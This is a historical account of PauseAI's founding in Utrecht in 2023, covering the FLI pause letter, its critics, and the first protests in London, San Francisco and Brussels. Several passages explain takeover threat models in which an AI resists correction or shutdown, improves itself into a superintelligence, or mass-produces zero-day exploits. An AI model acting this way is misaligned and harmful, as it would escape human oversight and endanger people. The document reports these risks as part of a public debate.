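# The founding of PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023 and its first protests

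## The open letter of March 2023 and the idea of a pause

PauseAI is a volunteer protest movement that asks governments to halt the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur in Utrecht, started it in spring 2023, and its first demonstrations took place that May. The idea of a pause was already circulating by then. In March, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

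### GPT-4 and larger training runs

The American company OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model (a program that produces text in response to text), on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that also accepted images and scored in around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom tenth. GPT-4 reached the 99th percentile in the semifinal of the US biology olympiad but solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from the programming site LeetCode, and OpenAI warned that it still invented facts and made reasoning errors.

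A model of this kind is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, developers give it passages of text, have it predict the next word or fragment of a word, measure the error, and change the parameters slightly to reduce it. A training run repeats this over an enormous body of text, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. OpenAI then adjusted GPT-4 using human feedback on its answers, though the exam results seemed to come mostly from the initial training. Developers do not write the abilities into the model one by one, so they can finish a run without knowing everything the model can do.

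Companies made their runs larger because of a regularity in the results. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of text and the amount of computation ("compute"). Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. OpenAI used the same kind of curve for GPT-4. Its engineers trained small models with up to 10,000 times less compute and fitted the formula

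$L(C) = aC^b + c$

to them. Here $L$ is the loss, $C$ the compute, $c$ a floor below which the loss does not fall, and $a$ and $b$ are constants, with $b$ negative. Shortly after the main run began they forecast GPT-4's final loss from the formula, and the forecast proved accurate.

The returns are smaller than this may suggest. If $b = -0.05$, for example, ten times the compute removes only about 11 per cent of the loss above the floor. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, the exponents are small in many language-model experiments, and the curve is a local fit to data that is not guaranteed to continue. A developer also cannot infer from a forecast of the loss which abilities a model will have. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on most groups of a set of programming problems, but on one reasoning task, larger models had done worse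 than small ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and the compute used to train it, citing competition and safety. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the company's models, still credits the GPT-4 technical report with setting a precedent for publishing a model's strengths and limitations together. Withholding the compute figure mattered for the open letter because outsiders could not know how much compute a system "more powerful than GPT-4" would take.

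### The fear of losing control

The worry behind the letter was more about GPT-4's successors than GPT-4 itself. Training pushes a system towards a measurable objective, but developers cannot reliably inspect the finished model to find out what aims, if any, it has acquired. An aim that looks right in training may lead to unwanted behaviour in new circumstances. A chatbot would give a bad answer, but a system that could draw up and carry out long plans could do much more harm, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off. Such a system could therefore resist human correction without any malice.

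Researchers who connect this to extinction also assume that such a system might become a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. People could then lose a conflict with it, and nothing would protect them unless its goals happened to include their survival. The risk of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, is usually called existential risk. The letter's footnotes cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a 2022 paper by Joseph Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power.

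*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a student paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quotes the Future of Life Institute's summary of the argument, in which the danger comes "not from AI's potential malevolence or consciousness, but from its competence". It also quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, who granted that GPT-4 had a limited ability to form and carry out complex plans but thought it hard to rule out that ability in later releases. The argument was therefore conditional, and in 2023 it rested largely on extrapolation. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), a page of replies to critics, the institute admitted that it might be wrong to expect AI that matches the best humans at almost any task, but said that the implications were profound if it was right.

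### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March 2023, but DAIR (2023), the research institute of the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, puts its publication on Tuesday 28 March. News agencies reported it the next day. The Future of Life Institute had circulated the letter under embargo, and someone shared it on social media early.

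The letter asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, and products already on the market could stay in use.

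The letter quoted OpenAI's earlier remark that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of compute, and added, "That point is now." As precedents for a pause, it cited those on human cloning and on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its replies that six months would not be enough for all this, but hoped the pause would build the political will.

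Institute staff wrote the text in consultation with Russell, the Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI. A few researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes no chief executive of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, the companies a pause would have affected most.

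The number of signatures grew quickly. On 29 March, Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023) reported more than 1,000, and Kahn (2023), in *Fortune*, reported more than 1,100. Two days later the count had passed 1,800. A copy of the letter from 5 May shows 27,565, and by September the institute claimed more than 30,000. Struckman and Kupiec put the figure above 50,000 within two months, which conflicts with the institute's own dated count and is probably a mistake. Some early signatures were fake. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions those of Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The institute then began to verify signatures.

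Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. These signatories mostly wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies cover for being cautious. The paper was not peer reviewed, and those who answered were a small, self-selected group, but its finding that few of them expected a pause is consistent across the interviews.

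### Criticism and replies

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "more powerful than GPT4" was unclear, which made it hard to tell what would break the pause. The Future of Life Institute answered that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could cover runs above some threshold. That would work only if somebody could check the figures, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's, so a voluntary pause would have depended on each company's word.

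Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, doubted that any containment could work. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they pointed out that language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, that the know-how was widespread, and that a compressed model in the class of GPT-3 already ran on a 2020 MacBook. This argument is strong for small models but weaker against a limit on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which only a handful of companies could train. Narayanan and Kapoor also held that greater size was no longer the main source of improvement, but the companies evidently disagreed, given what they went on to spend on training.

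Other critics thought the letter drew attention away from harms that were already happening. Gebru, Mitchell and the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, whose paper on the dangers of large language models is the first work in the letter's footnotes, replied in a statement that DAIR published on 31 March. They pointed to the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power, and called for rules that force companies to disclose their training data. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, also said that hypothetical risks distracted from the enforcement needed immediately. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the letter cites, told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to worsen dangers such as nuclear war.

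Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that short-term and long-term risks both deserved serious attention, and that citing researchers meant claiming their support only for the sentence concerned. The two camps were closer on remedies than their tone suggests, as the DAIR statement endorses the letter's proposal for watermarking. They disagreed over whether talk of extinction draws political attention away from present harms, and neither had much evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor had a stronger objection to the letter's claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". The claim relied partly on OpenAI's exam scores, and exams designed for people reveal little about how useful a program is at work.

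Some critics also questioned the motives behind the letter. The blog post *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued that a pause on anything above GPT-4 would stop OpenAI while the companies behind it caught up, and noted that many signatories worked for such companies. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left it on poor terms in 2018, and the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Tegmark called the accusation "quite hilarious" and said that Musk had no part in the drafting. His reply addressed Musk's role, but a pause would have helped OpenAI's competitors whatever anyone intended. Others feared that other countries would catch up, and the institute replied that six months was too short for that.

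Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, argued in *Time* magazine that the letter asked for too little. He said the halt should be indefinite, because working out how to give a powerful AI safe goals might take decades.

### What the laboratories did

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the letter by video at an MIT event on 13 April. He said an earlier version had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and Gizmodo quotes him as replying, "We are not, and won't for some time." In that sense he found the letter "sort of silly". The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports his further complaint that the letter left out safety issues in the work OpenAI was doing on top of GPT-4. Altman did not promise to keep to the schedule he described, and outsiders had no means of checking it.

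On 30 May Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories besides those two and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. The statement did not mention a pause. The same day, the Future of Life Institute wrote in *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" and that competition had, if anything, intensified. PauseAI had already held its first protests, so the statement could not have prompted them.

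Governments reacted more than the companies did. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), a press release of 21 September, lists a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. But the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, said, "No new laws have passed." Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that the steering wheel and brakes for AI did not yet exist. No laboratory had paused in response to the letter, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

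The letter did not bring about a pause because it relied on companies to stop voluntarily, and any company that stopped alone would have lost ground. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who had signed, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely partly because the companies did not trust one another to do the same. Only governments could solve this problem, and the letter did not oblige them to act. The Future of Life Institute followed it with proposals for officials, beginning with *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) on 12 April, and later pressed for registration of large computing resources and licences for powerful systems. This was work for policy specialists. Worried members of the public could sign the letter, but it gave them no meeting to attend or group to join. Meindertsma set out to provide such a group, and PauseAI's main demand was the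 government-imposed pause that the letter had proposed only as a fallback.

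## Joep Meindertsma and the launch in Utrecht

In early 2023 Joep Meindertsma was 31 and ran Ontola, a small software and database company in Utrecht that he co-owned. According to the biography accompanying Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, he had co-founded Argu, an open-source platform for involving the public in decision-making. Ontola wrote software to give people more control over their data, and he was also working on Atomic Data, a specification for modelling and exchanging data. He had a similar concern about AI, complaining to Greenberg that a small group of people was deciding the fate of humanity and that nobody else had any say.

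### From interest to fear

Meindertsma told Greenberg that he had thought about AI safety for about seven years before it upset him. Until then, he had found the subject interesting but abstract, and had assumed that the danger would come after his lifetime and that somebody else would deal with it. Counting back from GPT-4's release puts the start of his interest around 2016.

Accounts differ on what first interested Meindertsma in AI risk. Van Heezik (2023) reported in *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* ("Superintelligence on the loose"), an article in the Dutch weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*, that he traced his views to talks by Nick Bostrom. Other accounts begin with Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Neither version gives a date, so it is unclear whether he heard a talk or read the book first. Bostrom's best-known example comes from a 2003 article, in which he imagined a superintelligent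 AI with the task of making as many paperclips as possible. It would do better without people, because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips.

Meindertsma named GPT-3 and GPT-4 as the systems that changed his mind. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, mattered more for the public mood, since many prominent scientists began to voice their worries after it came out. Meindertsma was struck by how quickly AI researchers' estimates of when superhuman systems would arrive had dropped since GPT-3. In the press release for its May 2023 protest in Brussels, PauseAI (2023) gave the example of a 2020 forecast that an AI would pass university entrance exams in 2050, which GPT-4 did in March 2023.

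Around the time of GPT-4's release, Meindertsma cried every few days for about two months. He later called this grief and compared it to accepting the diagnosis of a dangerous disease. He felt more sadness than anxiety, and was frustrated with people who accepted that the risk was real but did not act on it. If he remembers the dates correctly, he was still in this state when he set up PauseAI. The podcast in which he said this came out in April 2024, but he described the open letter as about nine months old, which suggests that he spoke around the end of 2023. A remark from much closer to the time supports his account. Khatsenkova (2023) reported in *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, published by the broadcaster Euronews on 14 June, that he had decided to "stop focusing on my database thing" because he was "quite scared".

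Meindertsma, a software engineer, was most afraid of AI finding zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws in software that its makers do not yet know about. He expected AI to become very good at this, and estimated that one such flaw cost around $100,000 to find. If an AI could do it for a few cents, many people would soon have many of them. Most would want to repair the software, but he thought repairs took a couple of weeks on average, while an attacker could strike at once. He told van Heezik that anybody might then write a virus that disabled most of the world's devices, and with them the supply of food, jobs and communications that depend on the internet. This required only a program better than a good hacker, not a superintelligence, so he preferred to speak of "catastrophic risks", a broader term than existential risk.

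The argument depends on the delay between finding a software flaw and fixing it. Meindertsma granted that the same AI could improve security, and if software makers had it some months before anyone else, much of the danger he described would go away. But no rule in 2023 required AI developers to give them that head start.

He also thought there was very little time, which explains the haste with which he started. In June 2023 he told Khatsenkova that there was "a real chance" of somebody inventing a superintelligent machine within a couple of months, and in November he thought an AI able to end humanity might exist within a year. Neither happened in that time, though he had only called them possible. He told Clearer Thinking that the chance of the next training run producing a dangerous AI was more than 1 per cent, and he considered that enough to stop. He accepted that a pause could come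 too early and deprive people of useful inventions. But he thought it reckless to wait until the date that the average expert expected, because nobody could predict what the next model would be able to do.

Nobody had a method for calculating that 1 per cent. Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, told van Heezik that there was no scientific evidence for the estimates of extinction risk then circulating. Meindertsma asked in reply how much that mattered when the risk was so serious. He said the scenarios were conceivable, and he thought that was reason enough for research and precaution. This is a weak reply by itself, because people can conceive of many disasters and cannot ban everything that might lead to one. His case was better where he relied on the people who built the systems, many of whom were worried too, and whose opinions were better informed, though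 still guesses.

### Why he started a movement

The open letter had given Meindertsma a policy to campaign for. When Greenberg asked him what a pause meant, he started with the letter and then explained that PauseAI, unlike the letter, wanted the pause to last as long as it took to make AI safe. By May PauseAI had also given up on voluntary restraint, and its press release called on governments to impose the pause.

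Meindertsma wanted to start a movement, rather than write articles or lobby officials on his own, because of how people reacted when he told them about the danger. Some dismissed it as science fiction, and some did not want to think about it. Others said it would not matter, since everyone would be dead. He saw these answers as ways of coping. He thought people find a threat much harder to accept when they cannot protect themselves, and that they might believe the bad news more readily if they could do something about it, such as join a protest or write to a representative. He based this theory only on his own conversations, but it explains why PauseAI offered tasks to people with no knowledge of AI, from designing posters to emailing politicians.

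He took a break from running his company, Ontola, to work on PauseAI full time. The biography from April 2024 again describes him as its chief executive, but one who had decided to spend most of his time on preventing an AI catastrophe.

### The date of the launch

PauseAI's *About Us*, the group's own short history, says it was founded in Utrecht in May 2023. Khatsenkova also wrote that June that the group had launched in May. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) gives the same month and city, but its wording is so close to PauseAI's that it hardly counts as separate evidence. Politico Europe's report of 24 May 2023 on the Brussels protest instead said the group had launched a month earlier, which would mean late April.

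PauseAI's website also provides weak evidence for Politico's version. Its instructions for adding an article include a sample heading dated 14 April 2023 and still point to a copy of the code under Meindertsma's personal account. Programmers often type the current date into such examples. If he did so here, he was building the site about two weeks after the open letter appeared. But he could equally have made up the date or copied it from elsewhere, and the site may not have been public when he wrote the example.

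The latest possible date is easier to establish. The list of past protests on the website of PauseAI begins with one outside Google DeepMind's London office from 19 to 22 May, followed by one at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. The organisers had advertised the London protest beforehand on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, and in the same notice they invited readers to the protests in San Francisco and Brussels. PauseAI must therefore have been recruiting in several countries before 19 May. (The list also conflicts with the group's statement that the Brussels protest on 23 May was its first public action.)

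PauseAI set up a legal entity only later, so no founding document can settle the date. Most likely, Meindertsma began work in the second half of April and the group started to act in public in May. Both dates would then be correct, with Politico counting from when he began and PauseAI from when the group became publicly active. An April start also leaves a more believable amount of time to prepare protests in three cities.

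### The first weeks

PauseAI began as little more than a website and a chat server. In November 2023 van Heezik still introduced Meindertsma as the initiator of "the website Pause AI", though he then described a movement with members in several countries.

The site was open source, so anybody could read and copy its code. Each article was a plain text file with a title, a date and a description at the top. To add one, a volunteer copied the whole site, put in the new file and asked for the change to be accepted. Once somebody with permission approved it, the article went online automatically. Programmers usually work together on software this way, and it let strangers contribute without Meindertsma having to publish the articles himself. It would have been less inviting to anyone who had never used such a system.

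Volunteers met on Discord, a chat service. PauseAI asked people to sign up there for the Brussels protest and to read a code of conduct. For the London protest, the organisers also used a Facebook event and the hashtag #PauseAI. In PauseAI's notice, they described the group as volunteers, AI researchers (some working on safety) and engineers, with no ties to any company or organisation.

Khatsenkova put the membership at nearly 300 by mid-June but did not explain what made someone a member. People joined through Discord, so the figure probably refers to accounts on the server, many of which would have belonged to people who only read the messages. Meindertsma later told Clearer Thinking that the server had about 800 people, while the largest protest up to then had drawn perhaps 20. The protesters were often software or AI engineers, and he said the group was trying to attract a wider range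 of people.

PauseAI got press coverage quickly for a group of its size. Politico and Euronews covered it within weeks, and Morgan Meaker profiled it for *Wired* the same year in *Meet the AI Protest Group Campaigning Against Human Extinction*. Meindertsma thought journalists were interested because nobody else was protesting against AI on these grounds. Some of the later protests got almost no coverage.

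### Otto Barten and the Existential Risk Observatory

Meindertsma's closest Dutch ally was Otto Barten, the director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to reduce existential risk by informing the public debate. Barten had founded it some years earlier and announced it on an online effective altruism platform. By late 2023 it was his full-time job, funded with help from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and invested early in Anthropic. According to van Heezik, Barten too had come to the subject through Bostrom's talks.

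Little evidence suggests that the Observatory launched or ran PauseAI. PauseAI names Meindertsma alone as its founder, and its press release for Brussels does not mention the Observatory. Barten now sits on the board of PauseAI Global, the international body that grew out of the Dutch initiative, but PauseAI had no board in its first weeks. The clearest sign of early cooperation is an article that Meindertsma and Barten wrote for *Time* in the summer of 2023, each under the name of his own organisation.

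In that article Barten and Meindertsma argued that the danger comes from a feedback loop. An AI that could do nearly all mental tasks as well as a person could also do AI research and help build a better AI, which would be better still at research. They saw no established limit to this process and thought it might end in a superintelligence, which might then wipe out humanity without meaning to, as people have done to animal species while producing food. They compared a conflict with it to a chess game against the champion Magnus Carlsen, in which an ordinary player cannot predict Carlsen's moves but can be certain that he will win.

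A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the article also appeared, objected to the comparison. He wrote that the more intelligent side does not always win, since he could beat a strong chess program that started without its queen, and a bear could beat him in a cage despite his doctorate. We know that Carlsen would win because of his record against other players, and no such record exists for wars between people and machines. Another commenter replied that an AI would have the advantage in knowledge and speed, and asked what could count as proof short of a catastrophe. The objection shows that the chess example proves very little, but Barten and Meindertsma's case for a pause survives without it. Their case requires only a serious chance that people would lose such a conflict, and the reader himself allowed that an AI might win.

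Meindertsma had less success with the established Dutch digital rights groups. In June 2023 he helped start a petition titled "Politiek, neem controle over AI" ("Politicians, take control of AI"), which the writer Bas Heijne, the journalist Sander Schimmelpenninck and other well-known people signed. His first draft had emphasised existential risk more. He told van Heezik that fewer people would have signed that version, so the final text focused mainly on prejudice, disinformation and threats to privacy. Bits of Freedom and Waag Futurelab, two Dutch organisations that work on technology and civil rights, refused to sign because it still mentioned existential risk.

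Like the open letter's critics, the digital rights groups worried that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and like Dobbe they suspected technology companies of using it to avoid regulation. That suspicion may be right about some executives, but it fits Meindertsma poorly, since he was asking governments to forbid what those companies most wanted to do. He saw no conflict between the two sets of worries and said that people who feared extinction cared about the other dangers too. But in the petition he had moved existential risk into the background mainly to collect more signatures, which gave the groups some reason to doubt that the two would always get equal weight.

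## The first protests, 19 to 23 May 2023

PauseAI's first protests took place in London, San Francisco and Brussels over five days in May 2023. Reporters found two people outside Google DeepMind's office in London and five outside Microsoft's in Brussels, and no reporter seems to have counted the picket at OpenAI in San Francisco. The organisers announced this timetable, in local time:

| Date | Place | Announced hours | Reported turnout |
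|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 19 May | Google DeepMind, Handyside Street, London | 12:00 to 14:00 | 2 |
| Saturday 20 and Sunday 21 May | Effective Altruism Global, Tobacco Dock, London | 12:00 to 14:00 | no known count |
| Saturday 20 May, for three days | OpenAI, 3180 18th Street, San Francisco | from 13:00 | no known count |
| Monday 22 May | Google DeepMind, London | 17:00 to 20:00 | no known count |
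| Tuesday 23 May | Microsoft, Rue Montoyer 51, Brussels | 11:45 to 13:00 | 5 |

### London

Alistair Stewart, a 27-year-old master's student, organised the London protests. In his plan on PauseAI's website, he hoped to get up to 30 people to the first one and to repeat it regularly, perhaps every week. Four people, including Stewart himself, replied online beforehand, two saying they would come and two that they might. He wanted to put pressure on DeepMind, but went to Effective Altruism Global, a conference for effective altruists, mainly to find recruits.

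Stewart called for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most mental tasks as well as a person. In a shorter notice for the same protest, the organisers instead asked for a global moratorium on systems more powerful than GPT-4. This demand was closer to the open letter and easier to turn into a rule, since there is no agreed test for AGI.

He was short of time. He planned to print a banner for two people to hold but no placards in bulk, partly because he did not know which messages would work. Others could make their own from cardboard, with slogans he suggested, such as "What if we can't pull the plug?" and "We killed off the Neanderthals; will AI kill us off?" He also planned to hand out copies of the open letter and possibly Yudkowsky's article from *Time*. He had little research to draw on, since according to *Go Mobilize* (2023),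 an essay on what AI campaigners could learn from protests against genetically modified crops, nobody had done significant work on whether AI protests were effective.

According to one suggested slogan, AI safety researchers saw a 30 per cent chance of bad outcomes from superintelligence. The figure may come from a 2021 survey of 44 AI risk researchers. *Alistair's Shortform*, an Effective Altruism Forum post apparently by Stewart, gives their median estimate of existential risk as 32.5 per cent. Such a sample would be expected to give a high figure, because people who think the risk is negligible seldom make a career of studying it.

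In the same post, Alistair asked why people were not taking direct action to pause AI. His examples, most of them from the British climate movement, included pickets, strikes, roadblocks and the sabotage of computing infrastructure. He argued that disruption forces people to think about an idea they had ignored. He also argued that a moratorium on AI might be easier to win than one on new fossil fuel licences, because fewer and perhaps weaker companies stood in the way.

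Another user objected that this looked like a case of the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people separately consider the same risky step and the few most optimistic about it take it, even when the majority rightly think it harmful. He feared that blockades would make OpenAI's engineers hostile to safety work or make the subject look crazy. He also said that people worried about extinction from AI lacked the broad expert agreement that climate protesters had. Alistair answered that supporting a moratorium did not require believing in extinction, since powerful AI could cause other kinds of catastrophe. The objection applies much more to roadblocks than to what Stewart organised in May, which he promised would be a lawful protest on the public pavement, with respectful conversation and a tone that was "informative, inclusive and even humorous".

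The only detailed account of it is Foot's (2023) article *Watch out! The robots are coming*, published on 26 May in the *Camden New Journal*, a local weekly. Foot met two campaigners, Stewart and a 23-year-old AI research engineer, Joseph Miller, who later became director of PauseAI UK. They had a banner and a table with academic papers and chocolate brownies. They told him they were not singling out DeepMind. Stewart thought AI was plausibly a bigger threat to humanity's existence than climate change, and Miller warned of a "take-off" through the same feedback loop that Barten and Meindertsma described in *Time*. DeepMind did not supply a comment.

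Foot did not give the date of the protest, but he mentioned that BT's plan to shed 55,000 workers dominated the news that day. BT announced the plan on Thursday 18 May and newspapers covered it widely the next morning, so he almost certainly saw the Friday session. No published attendance count seems to exist for the weekend or for Monday evening, when more people may have come.

Two years later, Foot claimed in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* that the *Islington Tribune*, the *Camden New Journal*'s sister paper, had been the only paper to report on the group's King's Cross protest. This is nearly right, but PauseAI's press list includes both papers under the DeepMind protest, and Politico mentioned the London protest in part of a sentence.

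### San Francisco

Much less evidence survives of the picket outside OpenAI. PauseAI's *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023) announced that it would begin at 1 pm on Saturday 20 May and last three days. The anonymous organisers described themselves as a group of people concerned about AI safety. They planned to carry signs and wanted an international AI safety summit. They said they chose OpenAI because it was in the lead with GPT-4 and had sped up AI development by letting other companies' software plug into its models. They also said they had "a lot of respect" for the people who worked there. The announcement does not mention Holly Elmore, who later founded the separate PauseAI US.

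The idea may have come from a software engineer in Portland, Oregon, who had proposed a week-long picket of OpenAI online that spring and asked for help. Most replies were discouraging. Some readers thought a protest would make OpenAI less willing to cooperate on safety, and that quiet work with the company would achieve more. Others complained that he had no concrete demand. One pointed out that people would turn up at random times during the week, find nobody there and leave. The picket PauseAI announced had a fixed starting time, a shorter run and a demand, so its organisers may have taken some of this advice. It is not certain that he was one of the organisers.

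### Brussels

On Tuesday 23 May five members of PauseAI stood outside Microsoft's premises on Rue Montoyer, in Brussels's European quarter. In *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, published by Politico Europe the next day, Volpicelli (2023) mentions one placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable." Besides Meindertsma, he identified Ruben Dieleman, who worked for Otto Barten's Existential Risk Observatory. Dieleman's presence linked the two organisations before Barten and Meindertsma's joint article that summer. Another protester was a robotics student who would not give his name.

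According to Volpicelli, the five were protesting against an AI event that Microsoft was hosting there. PauseAI did not mention the event in its announcement. It said it chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was in a race with Google and Anthropic that rewarded companies for neglecting safety. The protest may have been timed to the event, or the two may have coincided by chance.

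There is no good evidence that Sam Altman spoke at it. Volpicelli names no speakers, and mentions Altman only as touring Europe to meet leaders such as Pedro Sánchez and Emmanuel Macron. He reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was in Brussels that week for talks with legislators. Altman spoke the next day at University College London (UCL), and the technology site TechPowerUp reported that demonstrators gathered outside the building. Anyone who confused the two days could easily have placed him in Brussels.

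Microsoft responded that it was "optimistic" about AI and that everyone who built or used it had a duty to do so responsibly. Meindertsma had arranged to meet an official from a European Commissioner's private office on the same Tuesday, but the meeting did not take place that day. He told Volpicelli that he wanted to get people "in an 'act' mode" and contacting their politicians. The group's Discord server then had about 140 members, roughly half the number Euronews reported three weeks later.

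Politico's report was the first in an outlet with readers across Europe. It was unflattering, with "rag-tag" in the headline and "puny" in the text, but Volpicelli took the demands seriously and noted that members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law had also called for an international conference on AI.

### Which protest came first

Stewart's protest in London came first. It began at noon on Friday, about 33 hours before the announced start of the San Francisco picket and four days before the Brussels protest. All three have been called the first. The San Francisco organisers promised "the first protest in history to address AI safety", the *Camden New Journal* used "first ever" in its headline about the London protest, and the history on PauseAI's website calls Brussels "our first public action". Fortune repeated the claim about Brussels in 2026.

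The San Francisco claim was probably made before anyone knew that protests in London would start a day earlier. It also depends on what counts as AI safety, since campaigners against autonomous weapons had demonstrated in Berlin in 2019. If the term means preventing people from losing control of AI, the protests of these five days may well have been the first organised ones anywhere.

Brussels is harder to defend as PauseAI's first protest. PauseAI's list of past protests marks the UCL demonstration of 24 May as "not officially PauseAI", but has no such note for the earlier ones in London and San Francisco. Stewart planned to put PauseAI's logo on his banner. The San Francisco and Brussels announcements share a sentence about the company being well placed "to take responsibility and support a pause on giant AI experiments". Volpicelli, writing the day after Brussels, credited the group with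 all three protests.

Brussels was not the movement's first protest, but the statement makes sense if "our" refers to Meindertsma and the people around him. Volunteers ran the other two protests, in London and San Francisco, and Brussels seems to have been the first that Meindertsma attended. It was also the first to get international coverage. The history probably drew on Politico's article, since it places the protest outside Microsoft's "Brussels lobbying office", which is Politico's phrase, while PauseAI's announcement had called the building the Microsoft Innovation Center. The article mentions London and San Francisco in one sentence near the end.

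PauseAI's press list complicates matters further by describing an *Express* article as coverage of the "first London protest (not officially PauseAI)". This must be the UCL demonstration, which came five days after Stewart and Miller set up their table. Local reporters use the earlier date. Valentine Jones, in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI* (*Westminster Extra*, 2025), calls the King's Cross stall the first PauseAI protest in the UK, and Loubser, in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, recalls it that July as a two-man protest.

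### The press release and the survey of researchers

PauseAI published its press release for the Brussels protest in Dutch and English, but not in French, the city's main language. The two versions are nearly identical. In both, PauseAI asked governments to hold a summit, because neither companies nor single countries would want to pause first.

The release opens with the claim that half of AI researchers see a chance of 10 per cent or more that the invention of superhuman AI will mean the end of humanity, followed by the question of whether readers would board an aeroplane if half of the engineers gave it a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The figure and the aeroplane comparison closely follow an essay by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin in the *New York Times* of 24 March 2023. Stewart drew on the same essay in King's Cross, when he told Foot that people had already lost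 their "first contact with AI" to social media algorithms.

The figure comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a small research group in California. It wrote to about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 738 of them, or 17 per cent, replied. AI Impacts worded its questions on extinction in several ways and gave some of them only to random subsets of the respondents. In one question, it asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 10 per cent.

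Only 162 people answered that question, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in April 2023, a month before the press release. "Half of AI researchers" therefore meant about 80 people. The question also covered both extinction and permanent disempowerment, while PauseAI mentioned only "the end of humanity". The survey's figure would include a future in which people survive under the control of machines, which most readers would not take the claim to mean.

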